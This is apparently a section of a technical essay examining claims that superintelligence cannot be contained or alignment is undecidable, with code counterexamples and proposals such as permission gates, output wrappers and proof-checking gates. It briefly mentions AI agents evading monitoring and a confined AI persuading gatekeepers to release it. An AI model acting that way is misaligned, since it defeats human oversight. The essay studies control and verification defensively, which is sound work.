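Both `return` statements return a member of `legal`, so `play` never makes an illegal move. The proof requires that `legal_moves` is correct, that the time limit works, and that the engine cannot change the code around it. It holds however the engine chooses its moves, so the engine could be a neural network or any program in a Turing-complete language, and its choices could be computationally irreducible.

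Verification therefore requires a bound on behaviour rather than a forecast of it. How hard it is to prove or enforce a bound depends on the requirement. Ensuring that a chess program makes only legal moves is easy because the rules define legality exactly and a computer can check each move separately, just as a virus monitor can block every write to certain files. "Never turns a drawn position into a lost one" is also a bound, but enforcing it by checking each move would require determining which positions are drawn, and nobody has solved chess.

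## The 2021 argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that no program can reliably keep a superintelligence from harming people. It uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a superintelligence as an entity "smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The paper's theorem is correct, but its conclusion about superintelligence needs further assumptions. Intelligence alone doesn't make a system impossible to restrict, since a small program around a chess engine can limit it to legal moves, however clever the engine is.

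### Harm and containment

Bostrom divided proposals for controlling a superintelligence into two classes. Capability control limits what it can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet. Motivation selection tries to give it goals that are good for people. Alfonseca and colleagues describe weaknesses of both, but their proof assumes a best case in which someone has already written perfectly reliable control strategies in a precise programming language. They ask whether an algorithm could then control a superintelligence.

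In their definition, a superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output. R must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, so it can run any program. The machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict that R will harm humans on the input D, "and allows it otherwise". In code, the strategy looks like this:

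```python
def control(R, D):
    if harm(R, D):          # will running R on D harm humans?
        return "refuse"
    return "allow"
```

### The proof

To show that `harm` cannot exist, the paper uses a program that simulates another program and then does harm:

```python
def halt_harm(a, i):
    run(a, i)               # a simulation that cannot affect the outside world
    harm_humans()
```

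Here `a` is any program, `i` is any input, and `harm_humans` is some operation that harms people and finishes in finite time. The simulation harms nobody, so `halt_harm` does harm exactly when `a` halts on `i`. An algorithm that could predict harm for every program and input would therefore decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

This is the ATTACK example from the first section with a different last line. The proof reduces the halting problem directly to predicting harm, without using Rice's theorem. It doesn't need a definition of harm, only the assumption that at least one operation is harmful and running a simulation is not, so disagreements about ethics don't affect it.

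Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that a harm checker would have to simulate R in isolation to avoid causing the harm it is meant to predict. This does not follow, since a checker can examine a program's text without running it, as static analysers do. The proof does not depend on this claim.

### From all programs to one machine

The theorem concerns a checker that has to handle every program. To apply it to a superintelligence R, the paper also assumes that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that its input D can be any input to such a machine, and that R's language includes at least one operation that harms humans. The paper concludes that the containment problem is incomputable.

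The strongest argument for this conclusion starts with a single AI system that carries out any task it is given. One task could be "run program `a` on input `i`, and when it finishes, harm someone". If the system follows such instructions, an algorithm that could tell for every task whether the system will do harm would solve the halting problem. Only the tasks vary, not the system's program, so the argument applies even if developers need to check only their own program.

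Developers also cannot easily avoid the problem by building a more limited system. According to Alfonseca and colleagues, formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. An AI system that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change would need a Turing-complete language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. They also doubt that one can assume a superintelligence would have the "practical safety" of the unverified phone apps that people use every day without disaster. Supporters of the argument can add that a superintelligence might search for the checker's mistakes, as virus writers do, and that a single mistake could be catastrophic.

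However, the step from the assumption to the conclusion has a gap, because a machine can run every program without acting on the results:

```python
def r(d):
    run(d)                  # any program, unable to affect the outside world
    return "OK"
```

This program can simulate every Turing machine, and its language may well include `harm_humans`, but it is harmless for every `d`. The reduction works only if the machine also does harm when certain computations finish. A system that reliably refused harmful tasks would not do this, although it may be very hard to make it recognise such tasks however they are presented.

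Some programs written in Turing-complete languages can be formally verified. The seL4 kernel is written in C, and its proof holds whatever programs users run on it.

The paper also compares containment with the busy beaver problem. It mentions about 40 five-state machines that nobody had proved would halt or run forever, and calls it reasonable to assume that detecting harm is "harder from a computability point of view". People have since settled all the five-state machines. The claim is also wrong in the technical sense of "harder" if a computer can recognise harm when it occurs in a simulation, because a method for deciding halting would then solve both problems.

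In an earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 abstract makes this claim only about "total containment". In the later version, they also acknowledge that approximate solutions exist, and that in the best case people would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate".

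### What the press reported

These qualifications largely disappeared from the publicity. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines* and reported that the calculations showed a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible to control". The next day's headlines included TNW's *Containment algorithms won’t stop super-intelligent AI, scientists warn* (2021). ScienceAlert was still running the story two years later. In *Calculations Suggest It'll Be Impossible to Control a Super-Intelligent AI*, Nield (2023) linked it to worries about ChatGPT and answered the question of whether such an AI could be controlled with "Almost definitely not".

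Manuel Alfonseca himself made a weaker claim in Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021), that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all". He thought the same was true of AI systems only as intelligent as people, and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. By that standard, something that "cannot be controlled" may still be controlled most of the time.

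In the press release, Iyad Rahwan, another co-author, explained the result differently. He said that a containment algorithm might halt its own operations, and that nobody would then know whether it was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI. This describes a checker that may run forever. A deadline removes the uncertainty, because the checker can refuse any system it has not cleared within, say, an hour. It will then sometimes refuse a harmless system that needed more time to check.

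### The reply from Cambridge

*Response to ‘Superintelligence cannot be contained’*, published by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge on 25 February 2021, accepts the theorem but rejects the conclusion that AI safety is impossible. Engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones, and some programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

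This answers the headlines well. It deals less fully with the case of one obedient system with infinitely many possible tasks, because the program there is already a particular one. But developers can instead ask whether that program is harmless on every task. This question has a single answer, which they may be able to prove, as we can for `r`. If the system will carry out whatever task it is given, the answer is no, and the developers should change the system.

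CSER also challenges the assumption about arbitrary programs. An AI system could be built not to run arbitrary subroutines, and even a very capable one would not need to, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. It would mostly run routines that are likely to finish and to help with its task. Similarly, a person with pencil and paper can in principle carry out any program, but people choose calculations that serve a purpose.

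CSER adds that AI systems may still be hard to predict in practice, and that their unintended consequences could be a major source of risk.

### Agents that write and run code

Developers have not followed the suggestion that AI systems should avoid running arbitrary programs. AI agents now routinely write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. Most of this code has an ordinary purpose, as CSER expected, but an agent may also run code found online or supplied by a malicious user. An agent that can run any Python program meets the paper's requirement of universality, except that its time and memory are finite.

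With a time limit, we can decide whether `halt_harm` would reach its last line by first running `a` on `i` in isolation up to the limit. As the previous section showed, no general method is much faster, but doubling the computing time is often acceptable. The test run is reliable only if the program is deterministic and receives the same inputs both times. A program that reads a sensor or a website may behave differently in the real run.

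A memory limit also makes halting decidable in principle, but in practice it mainly prevents a program from taking over the computer's resources.

Permissions help in another way, because they can make it unnecessary to predict whether a program halts. Suppose that a program can affect the outside world only through this function:

```python
def act(action):
    if action in permitted:
        perform(action)
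```

If `harm_humans` is not on the list of permitted operations, `halt_harm` harms nobody, whether or not `a` halts. The paper's proof relies on an explicit harmful operation, which is the easiest kind to block. Its `control` function cannot block that operation alone, because it has to allow or refuse a whole run in advance. With permissions, developers have to verify `act` and the barrier around the program, but not every program the agent might write. The seL4 proof is an example of this approach.

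Permissions work only if no permitted action leads to harm indirectly. If an agent is allowed to save a file that another computer later runs without restrictions, the original problem of predicting what a program will do returns. An agent that is allowed to send messages can try to persuade people to do what it may not do itself. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to let a confined AI give only yes-or-no answers. This would make persuasion harder but the AI much less useful.

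### Fox's objection

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), Matthew Fox, a physicist at the University of Colorado, argues that Rice's theorem does not apply to traits such as intelligence and containment. The 2021 paper states the theorem for "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, omitting the condition that the property be extensional, and concludes that whether a machine is superintelligent is undecidable.

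Fox considers these traits intensional (he calls them "syntactic") because they depend on how a machine computes its answers. He asks the reader to imagine a version of ChatGPT that gives the same answers but takes a year over each one. Few people would call it equally intelligent. He makes a similar point about moral machines. An autonomous bus with less than a second to avoid an accident has not acted well if it reaches the right decision too late.

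He defines a contained machine as one that leaks no dangerous information, either in its output or while it is running. A machine that briefly stores a dangerous secret in memory is therefore not contained, because someone watching the memory could read it. This is true even if another machine that computes the same function is contained.

Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not apply to such definitions, but the paper's main theorem does not use it. The same proof also works for his own definition of containment. Suppose a program runs `a` on `i` without revealing anything dangerous, then publishes a secret once the run ends. If such a simulation is possible, the program is contained exactly when `a` never halts on `i`, so containment in this sense is undecidable.

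Requiring a machine to be fast does not necessarily make intelligence decidable either. Suppose that `clever` is an intelligent program, and consider

```python
def t(question):
    if halts_within(a, i, len(question)):   # run a on i for at most len(question) steps
        return "OK"
    return clever(question)
```

If `a` never halts on `i`, `t` gives the same answers as `clever` after a short delay. If `a` halts after k steps, `t` answers "OK" to every question of k or more characters. If the delay is too short to matter and an intelligent machine must do better than answering "OK" to every long question, then deciding whether `t` is intelligent would also decide whether `a` halts on `i`. This argument fails if the test of intelligence only includes questions up to a fixed length, because one could in principle ask them all, with a time limit for each, as long as a computer can judge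 the answers.

Fox warns that intensional traits may still be undecidable, as an earlier section showed for writing a word to memory. He proves that a trait is undecidable if it consists of every program for one or more functions plus a finite, non-zero number of other programs. This criterion never applies to a trait with a time limit, because any program can be slowed down until it exceeds the limit, so no such trait includes every program for even one function.

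He also offers what he calls experimental reasons to expect containment to be undecidable. In five experiments, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI, tried to persuade a human gatekeeper through a chat interface to let him out, and succeeded three times. These results are a reason to worry about human gatekeepers, but not evidence about decidability, because a problem can be decidable even if people often get it wrong.

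### Refusing every program not proved harmless

Fox quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that if the task were to take a highly intelligent machine and work out how to control it, "we would be toast". Developers can instead decide what they build and what they allow to run. In particular, they can refuse every program that does not come with a proof that it is harmless:

```python
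def gate(program, proof):
    claim = harmless_claim(program)     # the statement "this program never harms anyone"
    if check(claim, proof):
        return "allow"
    return "refuse"
```

Here `check` is the proof checker from the section on seL4, and it always stops. If the proof system proves only true statements and the claim describes harm correctly, `gate` never allows a harmful program, even if an untrustworthy AI system wrote the proof.

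This policy does not contradict the theorem, because it refuses some harmless programs. One example is `halt_harm` with Antihydra, the six-state machine from an earlier section, in place of `a`. Antihydra almost certainly never halts, so the program is almost certainly harmless, but nobody can prove it. Refusing it is a minor loss, since nobody needs a program that harms people if Antihydra halts. A developer who wants to run Antihydra can delete the program's last line.

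In the 2021 definition of containment, only the words "and allows it otherwise" exclude a policy that refuses every harmful program but also some harmless ones. Some condition of this kind is reasonable, because without one a strategy that refuses everything would count as containment. But the definition requires the strategy to allow every harmless program, and a useful system needs far less than that. The theorem is that no algorithm can allow all the harmless programs and refuse all the harmful ones. An algorithm's errors can all be unnecessary refusals, so the "positive error rate" that Alfonseca and colleagues mention need not involve running any harmful program.

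How much one loses by these refusals depends on the kind of harm. Suppose that a program affects the world only through its final output, and that a computer can always recognise a harmful output. Then one can put any program inside a wrapper, as with the chess engine:

```python
def wrapped(x):
    y = program(x)
    if is_harmful(y):
        return "refused"
    return y
```

The proof that `wrapped` never returns a harmful output is short and the same for every program. If `program` is harmless, `wrapped` computes the same function. So for this kind of harm, `gate` rejects some harmless programs but accepts at least one program for every harmless function.

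The difficult cases are those in which nobody can write `is_harmful`. If the output is a recipe for a new drug, whether it is harmful depends on biology. A cautious version could refuse every recipe not known to be safe, but it might then refuse the discoveries people built the system to make. The concern about usefulness in "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" is strongest in these cases. The theorem does not measure how much usefulness is lost, because the paper assumes from the start that somebody has specified perfect control strategies.

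Refusing is also safe only if doing nothing is safe. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to allow harm through inaction, and if the definition of harm includes such inaction, a refusal may itself be harmful. Refusing to run a new system that nobody depends on yet usually leaves things as they were. If an AI system already runs a hospital's ventilators, its developers need a proven backup before they can let a gate switch it off.

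## Claims of 2024 to 2026 that AI alignment is undecidable

The 2021 paper on containment examined whether a program can predict harm, while newer papers examine whether anyone can verify alignment, meaning that an AI system does what people intend. Most of the newer papers' theorems correctly apply results from the 1930s to the 1950s, but several of their conclusions do not follow from the theorems.

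### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, assume that somebody has already written a judge, a program that takes an input and an AI system's output and returns True if the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the judge approves its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is aligned in this sense. (Their proof sketch covers only one of the two cases in the proof of Rice's theorem, the one in which a program that never answers counts as misaligned.)

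Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building systems from components with proven properties and making sure that every system eventually halts. They do not conclude that aligned AI is impossible. The earlier version and the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), both argue that once halting is decidable for a class of systems, other non-trivial properties, especially alignment, become decidable too.

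This is correct if the systems always halt and accept inputs of at most L bits, because one can try all the inputs, as with the ACAS Xu networks. It is false if inputs can have any length. Rice's result for always-halting programs already implies this, but there is an even simpler example, in which each program consists of a single return statement:

```python
def judge(n, k):
    # run program number k on the input 0 for at most n steps
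    return not halts_within(program(k), 0, n)

def t(n):
    return 5012
```

The judge always halts. It rejects the output `k` on the input `n` only if program number `k` halts on 0 within `n` steps. Since `t` returns 5012 for every input, it is aligned exactly when program 5012 never halts on 0. An algorithm that decided alignment for all such one-line programs, with any number in place of 5012, would solve the halting problem.

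If a misaligned system always halts, one can still prove that it is misaligned by trying inputs in turn until the judge rejects the result. A fixed time limit of T steps makes alignment decidable if the judge's verdict depends only on the output, because a program can read at most T symbols of its input in that time.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a decidable check may still take too long, and suggest limits on the order of 2^80 rather than 2^1,000,000. At 10^18 evaluations a second, 2^80 would take two weeks. But a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary has more than 2^80 possible six-token prompts.

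They also infer that verifying any finite computer takes a much larger one, which needs a still larger one to verify it, and so on without end. This is true of a verifier that tries every state. But the Astrée analyser, running on an ordinary PC, proved that Airbus flight-control software has no run-time errors without checking its states one by one.

One method Melo and colleagues propose for making a system halt is to subtract a growing time penalty from its reward. If no state is worth more than 10 points and the penalty grows by one point a minute, every state has a negative value after ten minutes. They claim that this guarantees halting, but it does so only if the system maximises this value, and whether a trained system pursues the objective it was given is the problem they set out to address. A counter that stops the system from outside does not depend on the system's goals.

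Their most practical proposal is a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with one it approves, like the wrapper in the previous section. The filter does not require alignment to be decidable, and it works for inputs of any length because it checks each output as it comes. Halting is useful here because the judge cannot check an output that never arrives. The authors say that the main difficulty is writing the judge, and that decidability does not guarantee alignment.

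### A program built against one system

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

- It is accurate: whenever it gives an answer, the answer is correct. It may also answer "don't know".
- It is trusted: some group of people assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at human level: it can solve every instance of a problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

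Take the problem of whether a program halts, and suppose that the system `A` always stops. Then consider

```python
def g():
    if A(text_of_g) == "halts":
        while True:
            pass
    return 0
```

If `A` answered "halts", `g` would run forever and the answer would be wrong. An accurate `A` therefore never gives this answer, so `g` halts. People who trust `A` can prove this in a few lines, but `A` has to answer "don't know". By the definition above, `A` does not reason at human level.

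In another version, the program calls `A` to check whether the program will halt within T steps. It halts at once if `A` returns "no" and otherwise runs forever. People who trust `A` can quickly prove that the program does not halt within T steps. But `A` has to return "don't know" unless it runs for almost T steps, because an earlier "no" would make the program halt within T steps. Like the similar bound in the section on irreducibility, this version applies to computers with finite memory.

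Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other semantic properties, and to systems that give probabilities. For any system that always stops and whose stated probabilities are always within 0.25 of the true ones, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 99%, but the system never gives an answer for it.

As in the proof of Rice's theorem, the program `g` depends on the system, and a different system may well recognise that `g` halts. Such a program can also be built against a person. Suppose a program waits a day for Alice to say whether it will halt, then runs forever if she says yes and halts otherwise. If Alice is accurate, she cannot say yes, so the program halts, and Bob, who trusts her accuracy, can prove that it does. By the same definition, Alice does not reason at human level either.

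So the theorem does not show that people can reason in a way that machines cannot, and Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that it does. They acknowledge that their results are worst-case and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that improving `A` to handle `g` does not help for long, because someone can build a new program that the improved version cannot handle. This is a practical concern if attackers have access to the system, as virus writers have access to virus scanners. For users who do not face such attackers, the theorem does not rule out an accurate and trusted system that outperforms people on every task they want done.

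### A trilemma for verifiers

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that a verifier of alignment can be any two of sound, complete and tractable, but not all three. A verifier is tractable if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal gives two arguments and calls them independent.

One argument, about computational difficulty, uses Rice's theorem for Turing-complete systems and, for feedforward networks, the result that verifying linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Where these results apply, the argument is enough to establish the trilemma, assuming P ≠ NP in the case of feedforward networks. But Agarwal's claim that deciding any non-trivial alignment property of feedforward networks is NP-hard is too strong. For example, the property "gives a positive output when all inputs are 0" is non-trivial, but one can decide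 it by running the network once.

Agarwal points out that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision are not Turing-complete, so only the NP-hardness result is relevant to them. Unless P = NP, that result rules out a verifier that is fast on every network, but not one that is fast on the networks a developer wants to use.

The other argument, about information, is that a fast verifier can test only finitely many inputs. For any finite set of tests, there may be an aligned system and a misaligned one that give the same answers on all of them, so the verifier must give both the same verdict. This is correct if the verifier can only query the system. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, so it can also read the weights.

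The paper's own example shows why this matters. Each system in the example has a single weight θ between 0 and 1. It returns 1 for inputs above θ and 0 for all others, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Nine tests at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 cannot distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06. A verifier that reads the weight can do so easily:

```python
def verify(theta):
    return theta <= 0.05
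```

This verifier is sound, complete and fast, so the information argument applies only to black-box testing. Agarwal also claims that this argument would still hold if P = NP, but a fast algorithm could then read a ReLU network's weights and decide the linear properties without testing inputs one by one.

Agarwal reports a small experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. The aim was to verify that the network's output is at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. Interval arithmetic, the method from the section on static analysers, confirmed this for a smaller square covering 49% of the area but could not confirm it for squares covering 64% or more. Agarwal presents this as confirmation of the trilemma.

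A more exact method would settle the question, though. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so it is enough to check the corners of each piece, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. The network may not have the property, since it was only 95% accurate on a test grid.

The paper's advice on safety claims doesn't depend on these arguments. Agarwal asks developers to state which of the three properties their method gives up, which inputs and specification the guarantee covers, and what it doesn't cover.

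### All finite machines and one finite machine

A common reply to undecidability arguments is that real computers have finite memory. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) tries to answer it with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

The theorem is about finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as people standing in a queue. Some statements are true of all finite structures. One example is "if the objects stand in a line, one of them is last", which is false for the infinite line of whole numbers. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is true of all finite structures. (First-order logic can express "all objects" and "some object", but not "all sets of objects".)

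To prove this, one writes a statement that describes a complete run of a given Turing machine as a grid of times and tape cells. The first row is the starting position, each later row follows from the one before by the machine's rules, and the machine halts in some row. A finite grid fits this description exactly when the machine halts, so the statement "nothing fits this description" is true of all finite structures exactly when the machine never halts.

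Gumbau Mezquita concludes that using machines that halt does not solve the problem. He agrees that safety is decidable for one fixed finite structure, but argues that a general AI system may modify itself into any possible finite hardware configuration. A guarantee would therefore have to cover all of them, and he argues that this universal question is undecidable.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem, however, does not apply to any single machine. Even a question about all machines with at most 10^30 bits of memory is decidable in principle, because there are finitely many of them. Such questions become undecidable only if memory has no upper limit, because the finite grids together then describe computations of unlimited length. The theorem therefore does not refute the reply about finite memory.

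Self-modification does not affect decidability as long as the memory is fixed. A system that rewrites its own code is still one finite machine, because the code is stored in that memory. Gumbau Mezquita's objection has some force for a system that can keep acquiring hardware, since a verifier designed for fixed memory would not cover what the system does after its memory grows.

Even without a memory limit, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every statement. Some statements about all finite structures are easy to prove. For example, a finite line of objects must have a last one, because moving from any object to a later one, again and again, must eventually end.

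His argument about running time is stronger. He points out that checking a single finite system can be PSPACE-hard in the worst case, and gives the example of chess, which has finitely many positions but far too many to examine. He adds that this does not make every specification intractable.

### Systems that keep changing

Gumbau Mezquita also considers a function that turns each version of an AI system into the next. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine in advance for every version whether the function preserves that version's status as safe or unsafe. The main condition is that the function turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "is safe exactly when the next version is safe".

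This theorem is correct. But he infers from it that nobody can certify a system's lasting safety unless its behaviour eventually stops changing. Here is a counterexample that meets all his conditions:

```python
def next_version(p):
    def q(n):
        return p(n) + 2
    return q

def start(n):
    return 2 * n
```

A program is safe here if it answers every input and never returns 7. A program that always returns 5 is safe, but its next version always returns 7. So by the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its next version has the same safety status. But the versions that descend from `start` return 2n, 2n + 2, 2n + 4 and so on. These are all even, so every version is safe, although no two versions behave alike.

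He argues against using AI systems to supervise one another. Like Agarwal, he assumes that a verifier can only look at behaviour on finitely many inputs. He concludes that an adequate supervisor must be as powerful as the system it supervises and therefore needs a supervisor of its own, and so on forever. But a simple proof checker, like the one in the section on seL4, does not need to run the system, and it can be far less capable than the AI system that found the proof.

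Gumbau Mezquita discusses requiring an AI system to supply proofs, but objects that the system could then not take safe actions whose proofs are too long. This is a real drawback, but it does not lead to an endless series of supervisors.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. These theorems alone don't show that a particular model is unpredictable, for the reasons given in the section on irreducibility.

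### Undecidability as one premise among several

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) relies much less on undecidability. It argues that people disagree about what AI systems should be aligned with, that their views change, and that even with a fixed target, nobody can generally guarantee that a system will meet it in open-ended use. It also argues that aligned systems can still cause harm when they interact with one another and with society.

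Only the second claim uses computability theory, and Großmann also supports it with arguments that don't depend on whether alignment is decidable. He argues that AI systems can evade monitoring, that developers train them on imperfect substitutes for what people want, and that useful and harmful abilities overlap. He also points out that rare failures add up. At ten billion answers a day, one failure in a billion still means ten failures a day.

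Großmann acknowledges that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify, but still considers them relevant because a general guarantee must hold in rare and difficult cases. A guarantee for one system must cover that system's rarest inputs, and a proof can do this. But undecidability means that every verifier fails on some systems, and developers do not have to build those systems.

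Großmann omits some conditions of the theorems he cites. He writes that the 2021 containment paper showed that whether an action will cause harm is undecidable at runtime. But that paper's theorem is about complete runs of arbitrary programs, and a single action may be easy to check against a list of permitted operations. He also repeats Agarwal's claim about finite observations without mentioning that a verifier may be able to read the weights.

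### Calculators, couriers and a study from 1953

The argument often appears online in a shorter form. One forum post argues from the halting problem and Rice's theorem that nobody can prove a fully general AI system safe in every possible situation. A reader replied that Rice's theorem also applies to a programmable calculator, and asked whether it is therefore impossible to prove a calculator safe. Another reader answered that one can prove a given calculator safe, but not every possible calculator.

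The second reader added that the lack of a proof may be a sign of bad design, and that trained neural networks are badly designed in this sense. This is a reasonable worry, but it is about how hard trained networks are to understand, not about undecidability.

Another post cites Melo and colleagues to support the claim that provably safe general-purpose AI is computationally impossible, but their paper argues that people can build provably aligned AI systems.

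By early October 2026, the Ukrainian news outlet RBC-Ukraine had reported that mathematical limits make it impossible for AI to be 100% predictable and safe. It attributed this to research published in *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*, without naming the authors or the title. Rice's 1953 paper appeared in that journal, and the article explains his theorem, so the research is probably that paper. If so, the article also draws on another source, because it discusses a quantum algorithm from 1996.

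RBC-Ukraine names lack of time as the first barrier and questions that no algorithm can answer as the second. Its example of the first is a courier looking for the shortest route through several cities. According to the article, a computer needs 77 years for 20 cities and 8.4 quadrillion years for 30. These figures assume that the computer tries every possible route, at about a billion a second. A method known since 1962 reuses partial results and needs only about n² × 2^n steps for n cities. At a billion steps a second, this takes less than half a second for 20 cities and about 16 minutes for 30.

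The article's AI example has six safety parameters with ten settings each, or a million combinations. At the same speed, a computer could check them all in a thousandth of a second. The article notes that real systems have many more settings, but its example does not show that checking them is impossible.

### Four faulty steps

The papers and their popular versions contain four recurring mistakes, each of which has a simple counterexample:

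| Faulty step | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| From arbitrary programs to a given one | Every version that descends from `start` is provably safe |
| From unbounded to bounded computation | Alignment is decidable for a system with finitely many possible inputs, if it and the judge always halt |
| From no perfect verifier to no evidence | Researchers have proved safety properties of the ACAS Xu networks |
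| From undecidable to unsafe | A program that does harm only if Antihydra halts is almost certainly harmless |

Melo and colleagues make the second mistake in the opposite direction by extending a result about bounded inputs to all systems that halt. RBC-Ukraine makes the third mistake by reporting that scientists have given up trying to prove safety mathematically and rely only on limited tests.

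The fourth mistake is to confuse what is true of a system with what anyone can establish about it. Gumbau Mezquita avoids it by stating that his theorem does not imply that self-modifying systems are unsafe, and that whether a particular system ever fails is an empirical question. Decidability does not imply safety either, because a program that always returns ATTACK is unsafe even though its behavior is very easy to verify.

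Someone who cannot tell whether a system is harmless may still have good reason not to run it. The strength of that reason depends on what could go wrong and what tests have shown, and Rice's theorem provides no information about either.
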